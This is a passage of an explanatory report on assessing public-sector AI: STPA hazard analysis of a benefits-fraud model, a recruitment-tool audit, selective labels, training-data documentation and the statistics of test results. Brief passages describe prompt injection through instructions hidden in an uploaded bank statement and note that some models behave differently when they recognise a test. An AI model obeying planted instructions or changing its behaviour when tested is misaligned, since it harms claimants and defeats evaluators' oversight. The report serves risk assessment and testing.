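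System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines who or what controls each action and what information they act on. It has four steps.

The analysts begin with *losses*, the things stakeholders value and could lose. For the benefits office, these include an honest claimant's income, public money and claimants' privacy. The analysts then identify hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system that lead to a loss when conditions are bad enough. One hazard is that a payment stays suspended although the claimant is entitled to it. The analysts invert this hazard to get a constraint on the system: it must not leave a payment suspended if the claimant is entitled to it.

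Next they draw the lines of control. The software company sets the score above which the model flags a file, and the model passes flagged files to caseworkers. The head of fraud investigations decides how many files caseworkers must clear in a day. Caseworkers instruct the payment system to suspend or resume payments. Information should flow back along each line, and the drawing makes gaps easy to spot. If appeals go to a separate team, for example, caseworkers may never learn which of their suspensions were wrong.

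The diagram should reflect actual practice rather than job titles. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems, including a Dutch model under development to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The doctor makes the final decision, but if a hospital requires doctors to use the alerts, the model constrains that decision and belongs in the diagram as a controller. The same would be true if the benefits office required caseworkers to justify in writing every flag they dismissed.

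In the third step, the analysts work out how each action could be unsafe. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020), a set of teaching slides, lists four ways, which the table applies to two of the caseworker's actions.

| How the action goes wrong | Suspending a payment | Resuming a payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody takes it | A false claimant keeps getting paid | An honest claimant proves the claim and still gets nothing |
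| Someone takes it wrongly | An honest claimant loses money | A false claimant gets paid again |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The caseworker suspends before anyone reads the claimant's reply | The money arrives after the rent is due |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The suspension outlasts the investigation | Payments stop again before the claimant has received the arrears |

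Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe action could come about. One example is the suspension that comes before anyone reads the claimant's reply. The model flags an application, and the caseworker writes to the claimant, who has 14 days to answer. The reply arrives on day 10. The mail room meets its target of scanning letters within seven working days, but on day 15 the caseworker's screen still shows no reply, and the rules require a suspension. An honest claimant is left without money even though the mail room and the caseworker followed their procedures and the model performed within its specification.

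In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson writes that STPA covers component failures and also accidents of this kind, which come from interactions between parts that may all be working. A more accurate model would make the mail-room problem less frequent but wouldn't remove its cause. The office could remove the cause by blocking suspensions until the mail room has scanned everything that arrived before the deadline.

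An FMEA could miss this, because no part of the process fails to meet its specification. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied FMEA and STPA to an image generator for artists, spending 10 to 12 hours on each analysis. For training data preparation, FMEA identified 22 failure modes and STPA identified 22 unsafe actions. Both found that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups. STPA also found problems between teams, such as one team sending its filtering requirements to another too late. The same researcher led both analyses using the same interviews, so this is weak evidence that STPA finds more, but the difference is consistent with what each method examines.

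STPA does not deal with likelihood, as *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) points out, so an office that finds forty unsafe actions gets no help in ranking them. The 2024 study by Rismani and colleagues adds that control and feedback are a poor way to describe collaboration or social influence, and that the results depend on the analysts' values. The study suggests having several analysts compare their lists. STPA is also unlikely to uncover a loss that nobody names at the start.

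It would make sense for the benefits office to look for hazards with STPA, then estimate how often the worst ones occur and how much they cost claimants.

### A map of a recruitment tool

A map of the process can also expose gaps in a provider's own risk assessment. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (October 2026) describes an assessment of an AI recruitment tool for a municipality that was considering how to integrate it into hiring. The assessors mapped the tool using documents, a live demonstration and four interviews, two with the provider's representatives and two with municipal employees who had encountered the tool when applying for jobs elsewhere. They mapped the municipality's existing hiring process through ten more interviews. Each map consists of *sites*, pieces of information such as a candidate's answer, and *channels*, the steps that turn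 one piece into another.

The tool has two separate parts. A chat program asks candidates questions and records their answers. A scoring component translates each answer, scores it without reference to the others and combines the scores into a ranked list. Because this component scores one translated answer at a time, it receives few clues to a candidate's background. The provider's tests detected no gender or ethnic bias in the most-used scoring models.

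In some cases, however, the provider sends the scoring to outside human assessors, who read the whole interview, which gives prejudice more opportunity to affect the scores. The provider's tests and risk management did not fully cover these assessors. The recruiter's screen did not show whether a person or a model had produced a score. Candidates believed the chat program would evaluate them, and nobody told them a human might. Recruiters could open every answer but could not change a score, so disagreeing with the ranking took more work than accepting it.

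The provider's risk assessment had focused on the accuracy and fairness of the models. It did not fully cover risks involving the human scorers and the recruiters, which tests of the models would not detect.

The assessors then combined the two maps in three ways. The municipality could use the tool only to screen applicants and then discard the score, show the score beside the recruiter's own assessment of a video interview, or drop the video interview and let the tool draw up the shortlist. The tool and its test results are the same in all three. The study finds the impact most limited in the screening version, because recruiters judge the remaining candidates without being influenced by the score. The tool can still wrongly screen out a candidate in this version.

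Three months later, the municipality had added formal checkpoints and new documentation routines. The study covers a single case and doesn't compare the method with any other, and one of its authors co-owns the auditing firm, which was paid for the assessment. The maps also show where bias could enter but don't establish that it did. Still, some of the gaps are easy to verify. For example, anyone with access to the recruiter's screen could check whether it identified the human scores.

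The provider said its tool only supported recruiters and made no hiring decisions. The study argues that this claim encourages human oversight but also shifts responsibility to the customer. The benefits office should expect the same claim from its software company and ask what the caseworker would need to disagree with a flag.

### Language models with tools

So far the benefits model has only flagged applications. Suppose the software company offers to replace it with an assistant built on a large language model, a general-purpose system for processing and generating text, which the company rents from another firm. The assistant reads applications and attached documents, searches the office's records, writes summaries for caseworkers, emails claimants about missing papers and can temporarily hold a payment.

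The system would then pose many hazards besides false flags. A summary could include income that appears in none of the documents. An email could give one claimant's details to another. An applicant could hide instructions in an uploaded bank statement, and the assistant might follow them as if they came from the office. A hold would stop someone's money before a caseworker had seen the file, so the office could no longer count the caseworker's check as a control on that harm.

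STPA can accommodate such an assistant because a controller doesn't have to be a person. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) includes language-model agents among the possible controllers, alongside people, teams and ordinary programs. The assistant's searches, summaries, emails and holds can each go wrong in the four ways Thomas describes, which gives sixteen entries to examine. The order of actions adds more entries, such as a hold placed before the email asking for papers. If the office doesn't let the assistant place holds, four of the sixteen entries disappear, along with the most direct route to harm.

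The list can also go out of date even if no one at the office changes anything. One of the constraints in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) is that safeguards and oversight must match the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. An office can hardly meet this constraint if the language model's developer can update the model without notice.

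The software company may not know much about the model either. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act into a toolkit of guiding questions for recruitment systems that use another firm's model. The company that builds the high-risk system is responsible for its compliance, but it may depend on the model's maker for the evidence. Any gap in what the maker discloses then passes down to the deployer and the people the system affects. The toolkit still needs an empirical evaluation, but the dependence follows from the way companies build these products.

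A reviewer at the benefits office could put these questions to the software company:

| Question | Why it matters to the office |
| --- | --- |
| Whose language model is it, which version, and who can change it? | An update could alter the summaries after the reviewer has finished |
| What standing instructions does the assistant receive, and who can edit them? | One added sentence about vigilance could increase the number of false flags |
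| Which records can it read? | Notes about a claimant's health could colour a summary about income |
| Which actions can it take, and which need a person's approval first? | A hold can leave a claimant without money before anyone checks |
| What happens if a document contains instructions? | Applicants control what they upload |
| Does each statement in a summary link to its source? | Caseworkers have only minutes to check a file |
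| What does it do when the documents conflict or are missing? | A guess can read just like a fact |
| What does the log record, and for how long? | An appeal may come months later |
| How can the office stop the assistant and reverse what it has done? | One fault could affect hundreds of claimants in a day |
| What has the model's maker declined to disclose? | The accepting official should know what nobody has been able to check |

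The software company should demonstrate its answers wherever it can. For example, it could upload a test application with hidden instructions while the reviewer watches. If the company can't show which actions require approval, the office should switch off holds and emails until it can.

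## Where the training data came from and what it leaves out

A reviewer who watches the company run a test application learns what the system does with one file, but little about the data behind it. The company trained the original benefits model, which only flags applications, on thousands of old case files. The reviewer has to find out where those files came from, whom they cover, how old they are, who decided which claims were false, what the company removed, and whether it tested the model on files it had already used for training.

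### Source, coverage and age

If the company trained the model on files from this office and three others but the reviewer isn't told, nobody will notice that one of the other offices recorded every late form as a false claim. The source also matters legally, because EU data protection law restricts the reuse of personal data for a new purpose, and claimants gave their details to get paid. If the company had no legal basis for training on them, the office could lose the model after reorganising its work around it. The reviewer can pick fifty training records at random and ask the company to trace each one to an original file and to the agreement that allowed its use. If the company can trace only thirty, it can't account for much of its training data.

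The training data may leave out some people altogether. Suppose 6,000 of the 40,000 applicants apply on paper, but the company trained and tested the model only on online applications. Even excellent test results would contain no evidence about 15% of applicants. To find such gaps, the reviewer can compare the training files with a recent year's applications by age, household type, language and method of applying.

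That comparison is only possible if the office knows these things about its applicants. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) often doesn't. It uses a model to score requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and staff decide the high-risk ones. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering the year to March 2025, requires at least 70% of claimants to have answered an equality question before analysts use the answers. Too few had, so the analysts tested only one of the nine legally protected characteristics, age, which they could work out from dates of birth. They also tested nationality, which isn't one of the nine. The model referred non-UK nationals and some age groups more often than the comparison groups, but staff did not reject a larger share of those referrals. DWP decided to retrain the model but still reported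 "minimal concerns of discrimination", a generous conclusion given that it hadn't tested the other eight characteristics.

Old data causes a different problem. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined a program that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses to pick tax returns for audit. Some of its risk scores varied by sex, and the IRS had not updated them since 2001. FedScoop, a government technology news site, reported that IRS research had identified outdated models as a possible cause of racial disparities in audits, along with weak data on where children live and how they are related to the taxpayer.

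A reviewer should ask for the dates of the oldest and newest training files and list the rule changes since the oldest file. If the benefits office raised its savings limit last year, some people recorded as false claimants in the older files would be entitled to the money today. Testing the model separately on the most recent year's files would show whether this affects its flags.

### Selective labels

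Each training file has a *label*, the recorded answer that the model is trained to predict. In the benefits office, the label is "false claim" or "honest" and comes from past investigations. But the office never investigated most applicants, and the easy option is to label them all "honest".

Researchers call this problem *selective labels*. An earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone gets to see. The standard example is bail, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* discusses at length. A court can find out whether a defendant commits another crime before trial only if a judge releases that defendant. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples from medical testing, hiring, child welfare, credit and financial auditing.

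The problem distorts evaluation as well as training. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people want to improve. Suppose the benefits office runs its model for a year and investigates only the flagged files. Its records then list 480 false claims and 39,520 honest applications. Measured against those records, the model has found every false claim, but it has actually found 480 of 800, or 60%. A real office could not learn about the other 320 from its own files.

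Caseworkers' past suspicions get into the model in the same way. Suppose the office investigated 1,600 files a year before it had a model, and its caseworkers distrusted the self-employed. For simplicity, assume that self-employed people and employees make false claims at the same rate, and that caseworkers picked files at random within each group and caught every false claim they investigated.

| | Self-employed | Employees |
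| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Serious false claims | 200 | 600 |
| Files investigated | 1,300 | 300 |
| False claims found | 26 | 6 |
| False claims per application, in the records | 0.26% | 0.02% |
| False claims per application, in truth | 2% | 2% |

According to the records, self-employed people are thirteen times as likely to cheat. A model trained on these records would send caseworkers back to the self-employed, and the new investigations would add more false claims by self-employed people to the records.

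*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) defines the recorded label as a product, which shows where the thirteen comes from. Let Y be 1 if a claim is false, Z be 1 if someone investigated it, and X be the details on file. The recorded label is L = Z × Y, so

P(L = 1 | X) = P(Z = 1 | X) × P(Y = 1 | Z = 1, X)

The first factor is how often caseworkers investigated people like this, which is 13% for the self-employed and 1% for employees. The second is how often those investigations found a false claim, which is 2% for both groups. A model trained on L cannot separate the two factors.

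Training only on investigated files solves the problem in the table only because of the assumption that caseworkers picked files at random within each group. Real caseworkers pick the files that look wrong, so the files they investigate differ from the rest. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes training on the selected cases alone as the "naive" solution.

A statistician could instead try to correct for the selection. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers* has to make two assumptions to get a single figure rather than a range. The first is that, among files with the same recorded details, the decision to investigate is unrelated to whether the claim is false. This fails if caseworkers acted on an evasive phone call that nobody wrote down. The second is that every kind of file had some chance of investigation. If caseworkers never investigated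 pensioners, there are no pensioners' labels to give extra weight to.

In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard corrections often fail even when the records include everything the decision-makers saw. They suggest filling in missing labels where experts consistently make the same decision. This could be risky in the benefits office, where caseworkers may agree because they share a prejudice. They also suggest using the experts' consistency to check whether a model trained on such data is unreliable, which seems safer.

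### Random investigations

The most convincing check is to investigate some files at random. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, studied insurers that investigate only the claims with the highest predicted risk. They argue that this can make learning inconsistent, meaning that the estimates may never reach the true values however many claims the insurer investigates. If the first model scores a type of fraud low, those claims are never investigated or labelled, so the next model scores them low too. The researchers propose choosing claims partly at random. In their simulations, a well-known method for balancing learning against immediate results could be slow to learn low fraud probabilities, such as 2%.

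Random checks take a lot of work for the same reason. If the benefits office investigated 2,000 of its 38,400 unflagged files, it would expect to find about 17 false claims, but it could easily find 9 or 25 by chance. Its estimate of the number it misses could therefore be anywhere from about 170 to 480, even after more investigations than the model itself generates. Checking 400 files a year would give it an equivalent sample in five years, provided the pattern of false claims didn't change much. The office could read these files without suspending anyone's payment, so the checks should do little harm to honest claimants.

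The IRS audits some taxpayers for research, which gives it a statistically valid picture of who complies. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the IRS's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, describes the programme. Staff cuts threaten this kind of evidence. FedScoop reports that IRS staff have warned that fewer audits will mean less data for training models.

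DWP sends staff a mix of requests that the model flagged as high-risk and a random control group. Staff see no risk score and don't know which requests came from the model. DWP says the model is about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. This is a good design because outcomes in the control group don't depend on the model's choices. But DWP counts a referral as correct when a member of staff refuses payment, so its measure still relies on staff being right.

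Investigators miss some violations. GAO found that the IRS's estimate of underreporting by individuals rises from $145 billion to $278 billion a year when the agency adjusts its research audits for what examiners failed to detect. The adjustment is an estimate, and the IRS had not analysed the reasons for it. If it is even roughly right, many taxpayers whom the IRS audited and recorded as compliant had in fact underreported.

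Labels can also wrongly count against the people under investigation. In the fraud systems that *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) examines, nobody verifies the cases that a model classifies as fraud, and later models train on them as if they were all fraud. A benefits office would make this mistake if it labelled a claim false whenever a suspended claimant stopped replying. The reviewer should ask how many "false claim" labels are based on evidence rather than on a claimant's failure to reply.

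Some IRS models use no labels from past audits and instead look for unusual relationships between the lines of current tax returns. This removes one way for old suspicions to influence the models, but an unusual return isn't necessarily dishonest. In a pilot, one such model produced more tax per hour of audit work but also more audits that changed nothing. TIGTA recommended using audit results to monitor and refine the models. That seems sensible as long as the IRS keeps the results of random audits separate from those of audits the models chose, because the model-chosen audits would reintroduce selective labels.

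### Removed records and leaked answers

Developers usually clean data before training, for example by deleting duplicates and incomplete files. If the benefits company deletes every file without a full address history, it may remove most people who have been homeless. If it deletes cases under appeal, it loses the files most likely to reveal the office's mistakes. A table of how many files each cleaning step removed, broken down by group and label, would show both losses. A step that removes 5% of all files but 30% of files from people without a fixed address needs an explanation.

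*Leakage* means that a model gets information in training or testing that it would not have in real use. The simplest form is overlap between training and test files. Suppose the company tests its model on 1,000 files, of which 200 were also in the training data. If the model gets all 200 of those right and 70% of the rest, it scores 76%, although its accuracy on new files is 70%. Removing exact duplicates helps but isn't enough, because two applications from the same household can be nearly identical. The company should put all of a household's files in either the training set or the test set, and test on files that the office opened after the last one in the training data.

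A subtler leak comes from details added to a file after the application. For example, a field for the date of a repayment plan stays empty until a caseworker has found a debt. A model that uses this field will do very well on old files and badly on new applications, where the field is always blank. To catch this, the reviewer can ask the company to reconstruct a sample of files as they stood on the day of application and run the model again.

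### Datasheets and public records

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 that every dataset should come with a *datasheet*, as electronic components do. The dataset's creators would use it to answer questions about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. Other proposals set out similar documentation for particular fields. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, recommends documenting who decided on the labels and how they generated them, and highlighting labels at high risk of bias, such as those that depend on one person's discretion. The benefits office's "false claim" label would be one of these.

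A complete and honest datasheet can still leave open whether the labels are biased. According to *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, nobody can detect biased labels from observational data alone, because a difference between groups could be real or could come from the labelling. Finding out which may take a planned experiment or a closer look at a sample of records, and the datasheet gives the reviewer a reason to ask for one.

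Published records often give few details about training data. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public transparency record from December 2025, has nine entries on the data used to develop the model. DWP withheld eight, including those on the quantity, cleaning and representativeness of the data, under a freedom-of-information exemption for law enforcement. The ninth refers to the fairness assessment. Withholding details that would help fraudsters avoid detection may be justified, but the number of training records seems unlikely to help them.

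The withheld entries matter because the labels are past outcomes. According to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, the UK's National Audit Office found that DWP had trained the model on historical claimant data and fraud referrals. DWP told Parliament that, over three years, staff rejected around 7,000 requests that the model had identified as high-risk. If DWP retrains the model on those rejections, the model's own selections will determine many of its new labels. Outsiders can't tell from the record whether the training data also includes the control group's outcomes.

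### The inspector general's findings on the IRS

On 28 September 2026, TIGTA published a report on how the IRS documents its uses of AI. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) gives the main findings. IRS programme managers and data scientists told TIGTA that they had checked the quality of their data, but the documentation in the agency's AI impact assessments varied widely. Of five uses, which Bracken does not name, one had documents setting out the processes and procedures for testing, and the other four had no testing documentation.

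The IRS's research and analytics unit, which produces the agency's inventory of AI uses, said it had also considered whether the data were the right "fit", meaning good enough and appropriate for the purpose. Its managers accepted that better documentation would probably improve decisions about risk, but they had not prioritised writing down or standardising how staff should check data before using them in high-impact models. TIGTA warned that this could lead to inaccurate, biased or unreliable outputs. It recommended standard procedures and a written record of whether the data are fit for use. The IRS agreed and said it had implemented the recommendation.

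Five uses are too few to estimate a rate for the whole IRS, which has hundreds, according to Cohn (2026) in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*. The finding also concerns records rather than the data themselves, and the undocumented checks may have been good. But without a record, an accepting official can't tell whether a check was made, and a new data scientist can't repeat it after the person who did it has left. GAO has warned that staff reductions put the agency's AI work at risk, according to Accounting Today's *IRS AI projects fall by the wayside due to staff cuts*.

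M-25-21 already required each impact assessment to describe data quality, and the IRS (2026) issued its own AI governance policy in February, covering employees, contractors and vendors. Yet TIGTA also found problems with how the agency applied the memorandum's risk practices. The IRS replied that it would complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses as of November 2026, although the government-wide deadline had passed in April.

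GAO had found a similar gap in 2024, when it reported that the IRS had not finished documenting key components and technical specifications of the AI models that choose returns for its research audits, as MeriTalk's *IRS Must Document Key Components in AI Tax Gap Pilot* recounts. Those audits are supposed to supply unbiased labels, so the gap affects more than one model. Public reporting is also incomplete, since 65 of the 126 active uses in the IRS inventory in June 2025 were exempt from it or too sensitive for it, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

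### Models with undisclosed training data

The benefits office could demand the old case files used to train its flagging model. The proposed assistant is harder to examine because the maker of its language model may not disclose the training data. The reviewer should start by separating the data by source. The maker trained the general model on a vast body of text. The software company may have trained it further, perhaps on summaries that caseworkers wrote in the past. The assistant also reads the office's own records while it works. The company can describe any data it added and the office can inspect its own records, so the assessment should cover both even if the maker discloses nothing.

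The AI Act requires the maker of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The summary covers the main types of data and the largest sources, so it can show, for instance, that a model relied heavily on web pages. It doesn't list every document, so the office could not use it to check whether a particular claimant's old forum posts were included.

| What the office wants to know | From the contract | From the published summary | From its own tests |
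| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the maker obtain the data lawfully? | A promise, perhaps with compensation | The main sources | Nothing |
| How old is the data? | A stated cut-off date | A rough idea | Whether the assistant applies last year's rule changes |
| Which groups are poorly covered? | Usually nothing | Languages and regions, broadly | Differences between matched applications |
| Were the test questions in the training data? | A promise | Rarely anything | Results on newly written files |
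| Will the maker train on claimants' files? | A ban or a permission | Nothing about future use | Very little |

Matched applications are probably the most useful of these tests. The office could write 300 applications in two versions that differ only in whether the covering letter is in fluent or halting English. It could run each version several times, since a language model's output can vary. Suppose the summaries mention possible undeclared income for 12 of the fluent versions and 31 of the halting ones. That would be good evidence that the way claimants write affects the summary. The office would not know whether the effect came from the maker's data or from the caseworkers' old summaries, but it could still remove the letters from the assistant's input and run the test again.

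New test files also help with leakage. A high score on a published exam means little if the exam was in the training data, and only the maker can check whether it was. Files the office wrote last month can't have been in the training data of a model whose training ended last year. They stay useful only while they are private, so before the office runs them through the assistant, its contract should bar both the company and the maker from training on them.

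## What test results can and cannot show

Suppose the software company reports that its benefits model is 96.4% accurate. The figure is correct, because out of 40,000 applications the model correctly classifies 480 false claims and 38,080 honest ones. But a program that never flagged anyone would be right about all 39,200 honest applications and score 98%. Accuracy is close to useless when serious false claims are this rare. The office would learn more from the share of false claims the model finds, which is 60%, and the share of honest applications it flags, which is about 2.9%.

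### What the test measures

Choosing a measure is harder for language models, because many of their tasks have no agreed right answer. Developers often report results on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Nearly half of the definitions they found were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately. The articles date from 2024 or earlier.

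One of the review's examples is a maths exam that bans calculators. Examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's high score doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers. Likewise, if the company tests its proposed assistant on neatly typed bank statements, the office learns little about how the assistant handles photographs of crumpled ones.

Testers often use a second language model to grade the answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends checking these grades against human judgements on a representative sample. The guidance, from a group of government evaluators, also warns that automation favours whatever a machine can easily score. For example, an automated grader can check that a summary mentions every document more easily than that it is fair to the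 claimant.

Answer keys can be wrong too. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes grading errors that researchers found in a customer service benchmark. The errors made some systems look overconfident when they were confident and right.

PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started testing models on data it withholds from their developers. This prevents models from memorising the answers, but it doesn't help if the questions measure the wrong thing. To choose the right questions, an organisation has to start from what it needs to know. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) offers a draft method for building tests around an organisation's own objectives.

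### The model or the configured system

The company probably tested its model on complete files, with a flagging threshold it chose. The office's files have blank fields, and the office may want a different threshold. A reviewer should write down the version, threshold, instructions, data and permissions used in the test, and compare them with what the office will use. Any difference is a reason to repeat the test, even if the model got good results at another office.

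A test of the model alone also leaves out the people who use it. *ChatBench* (2025) compared how accurately a model answers questions by itself with how accurately people answer the same questions with its help. The correlation between the two was low, though some of this may be noise because the accuracy figure for each question is only an estimate. The caseworkers' check therefore needs its own test.

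### Setting the pass mark first

Suppose the office will accept a false-flag rate of at most 3%. Investigators confirm that 2,000 applications are honest, and the model flags 57 of them, or 2.85%. The measured rate is below the limit, but the true rate may not be, since another 2,000 applications would give a somewhat different figure. The 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3.5%, which means that if the true rate were any higher, a test of this size would produce 57 or fewer flags less than 5% of the time.

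Under Srivastava's rules, a claim about a rate counts as "supported" only if the upper bound is at or below a threshold that the organisation fixed before the test. The claim that the rate is below 3% is therefore "unresolved", which doesn't mean that it is false or that the system is safe. The office could test more applications. It could also raise its threshold to 4% after seeing the result, so the reviewer needs to see a dated record of the original threshold.

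What a test result shows also depends on how the company decided when to stop testing. Suppose it tests a system in batches of 300 and reports only the first batch with no failures. If the true failure rate is 1%, a single batch has about a 5% chance of showing no failures, but the chance that at least one of 20 batches will show none is 63%. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, includes questions about how evaluators chose the sample size, which analyses they planned in advance and how they dealt with optional stopping. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends registering the decision criteria publicly before testing. If there is no public register, a reviewer can at least ask for the results of every batch the company ran.

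### The rule of three

Now suppose the assistant writes 300 test emails and none of them contains another claimant's details. Let p be the true rate of such failures and n the number of independent trials. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

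p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication in a procedure, but only for samples of more than 30. The last column of the table is based on the assistant sending one email for each of the office's 40,000 applications.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year at that rate |
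| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% | 3,800 |
| 300 | 1% | 400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 40 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 4 |

So 300 clean trials are compatible with about 400 leaks a year. The office would need about 30,000 clean trials to support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or zero, but the test can't show that.

A single failure raises the number of trials required. One failure in 300 trials gives an upper bound of about 1.6% on the failure rate, and the office would need 473 trials with no more than one failure to lower that bound to 1%.

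A test that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. The same system would pass a test of 2,000 trials that allows up to 12 failures about four times in five, while a system with a true failure rate of 1% would pass less than one time in twenty. The office should therefore decide how often it is willing to reject a good system as well as how often it is willing to approve a bad one.

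Small tests aren't worthless, as Kaur points out. Suppose we want to know whether a failure rate is p or half of p. A clean result is more likely under the lower rate, by a factor of

[(1 − p/2) ÷ (1 − p)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A test with no failures on all 520 is about 14 times as likely at a true failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. The same clean result is therefore strong evidence about a common failure but very weak evidence about a rare one. Even a test with one failure favours a rate of 0.5% over 1%, because a 1% rate would produce about five failures on average.

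Kaur concludes that when a harm is rare enough, no benchmark of practical size can provide the evidence, and developers need some other kind. If the office can't tolerate even four leaks a year, blocking the assistant's access to other claimants' files while it writes an email would probably work better than adding more test emails.

### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, so that the result of one doesn't help to predict another. Suppose the 300 test emails came from 30 templates with ten emails each. Emails from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. A standard correction is

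effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of trials in each cluster and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 300 emails are worth about 158 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.9%. With ρ = 1 they are worth only 30, and the bound is 9.5%. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the clustering where it is large.

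Developers don't always report enough data to make the correction. In a test of Claude 2, an early language model from Anthropic, 4 of 328 prompts produced a response that counted as harmful. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that do so. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so the rate per response, which matters more to users, is unknown.

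The rule also holds only if test conditions match those in use. Suppose all 300 emails concerned online applications. The 1% bound then doesn't cover the 15% of applicants who apply on paper. If the assistant failed on all of them, the overall failure rate could be almost 16% despite the 300 clean results. A random sample of 300 applications from last year would have included about 45 on paper.

Mismatches of this kind are common. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that organisations often already have test cases, but not in the proportions that occur in use. Kaur compared two sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The designers wanted to imitate attackers, so the prompts might still resemble real attacks even though they don't represent ordinary use.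 Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, which breaks the assumption in another way.

Finally, the testers have to be able to notice a failure. When a study reports zero harms, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. If the office's testers searched the emails only for other claimants' names, they would have missed a stranger's bank balance that appeared without a name.

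### Repeated runs

Running the same 300 files ten times gives 3,000 results, but they aren't independent. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. The second has a wider margin of error because the questions are themselves a sample. More runs reduce the uncertainty about accuracy on the fixed set, but they don't remove the uncertainty that comes from testing only a sample of questions. In NIST's analysis of 22 language models, some pairs differed significantly on the fixed set but not across similar questions. The office needs the wider margin because it wants to know how the system will perform on next year's applications.

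Repeated runs are useful for a different reason. Suppose two assistants each summarise 90% of files correctly. One always fails on the same tenth of the files, and the other fails on any file one time in ten. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the difference with

consistency = average of (2s − 1)² over all files

where s is the share of runs that succeed on a given file. The first assistant scores 1 and the second 0.64. If the first assistant's failures all involve handwritten documents, the office can send those files to a person. It has no such remedy for the second.

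In tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, which combines consistency, robustness to changes and the ability to predict failure. An office can't infer from an accuracy score that a newer model is more reliable, although it may be. The group's comment to NIST describes running every task five times. It also recommends rewording instructions without changing their meaning, because systems that handle a failed connection can still fail when a request is rephrased.

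### A small group

Of the 2,000 honest applicants in the office's test, 100 belong to a small language community. The model flags 6 of them (6%) and 51 of the other 1,900 (2.7%). A newspaper could report that the model is more than twice as likely to flag honest members of this group. The company could reply that the difference isn't statistically significant. Both statements would be true, but the test doesn't show whether the model treats the group equally.

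The exact 95% interval for the group's false-flag rate runs from about 2.2% to 12.6%. A sample of 100 would produce six or more flags only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were at the lower end, and six or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were at the upper end.

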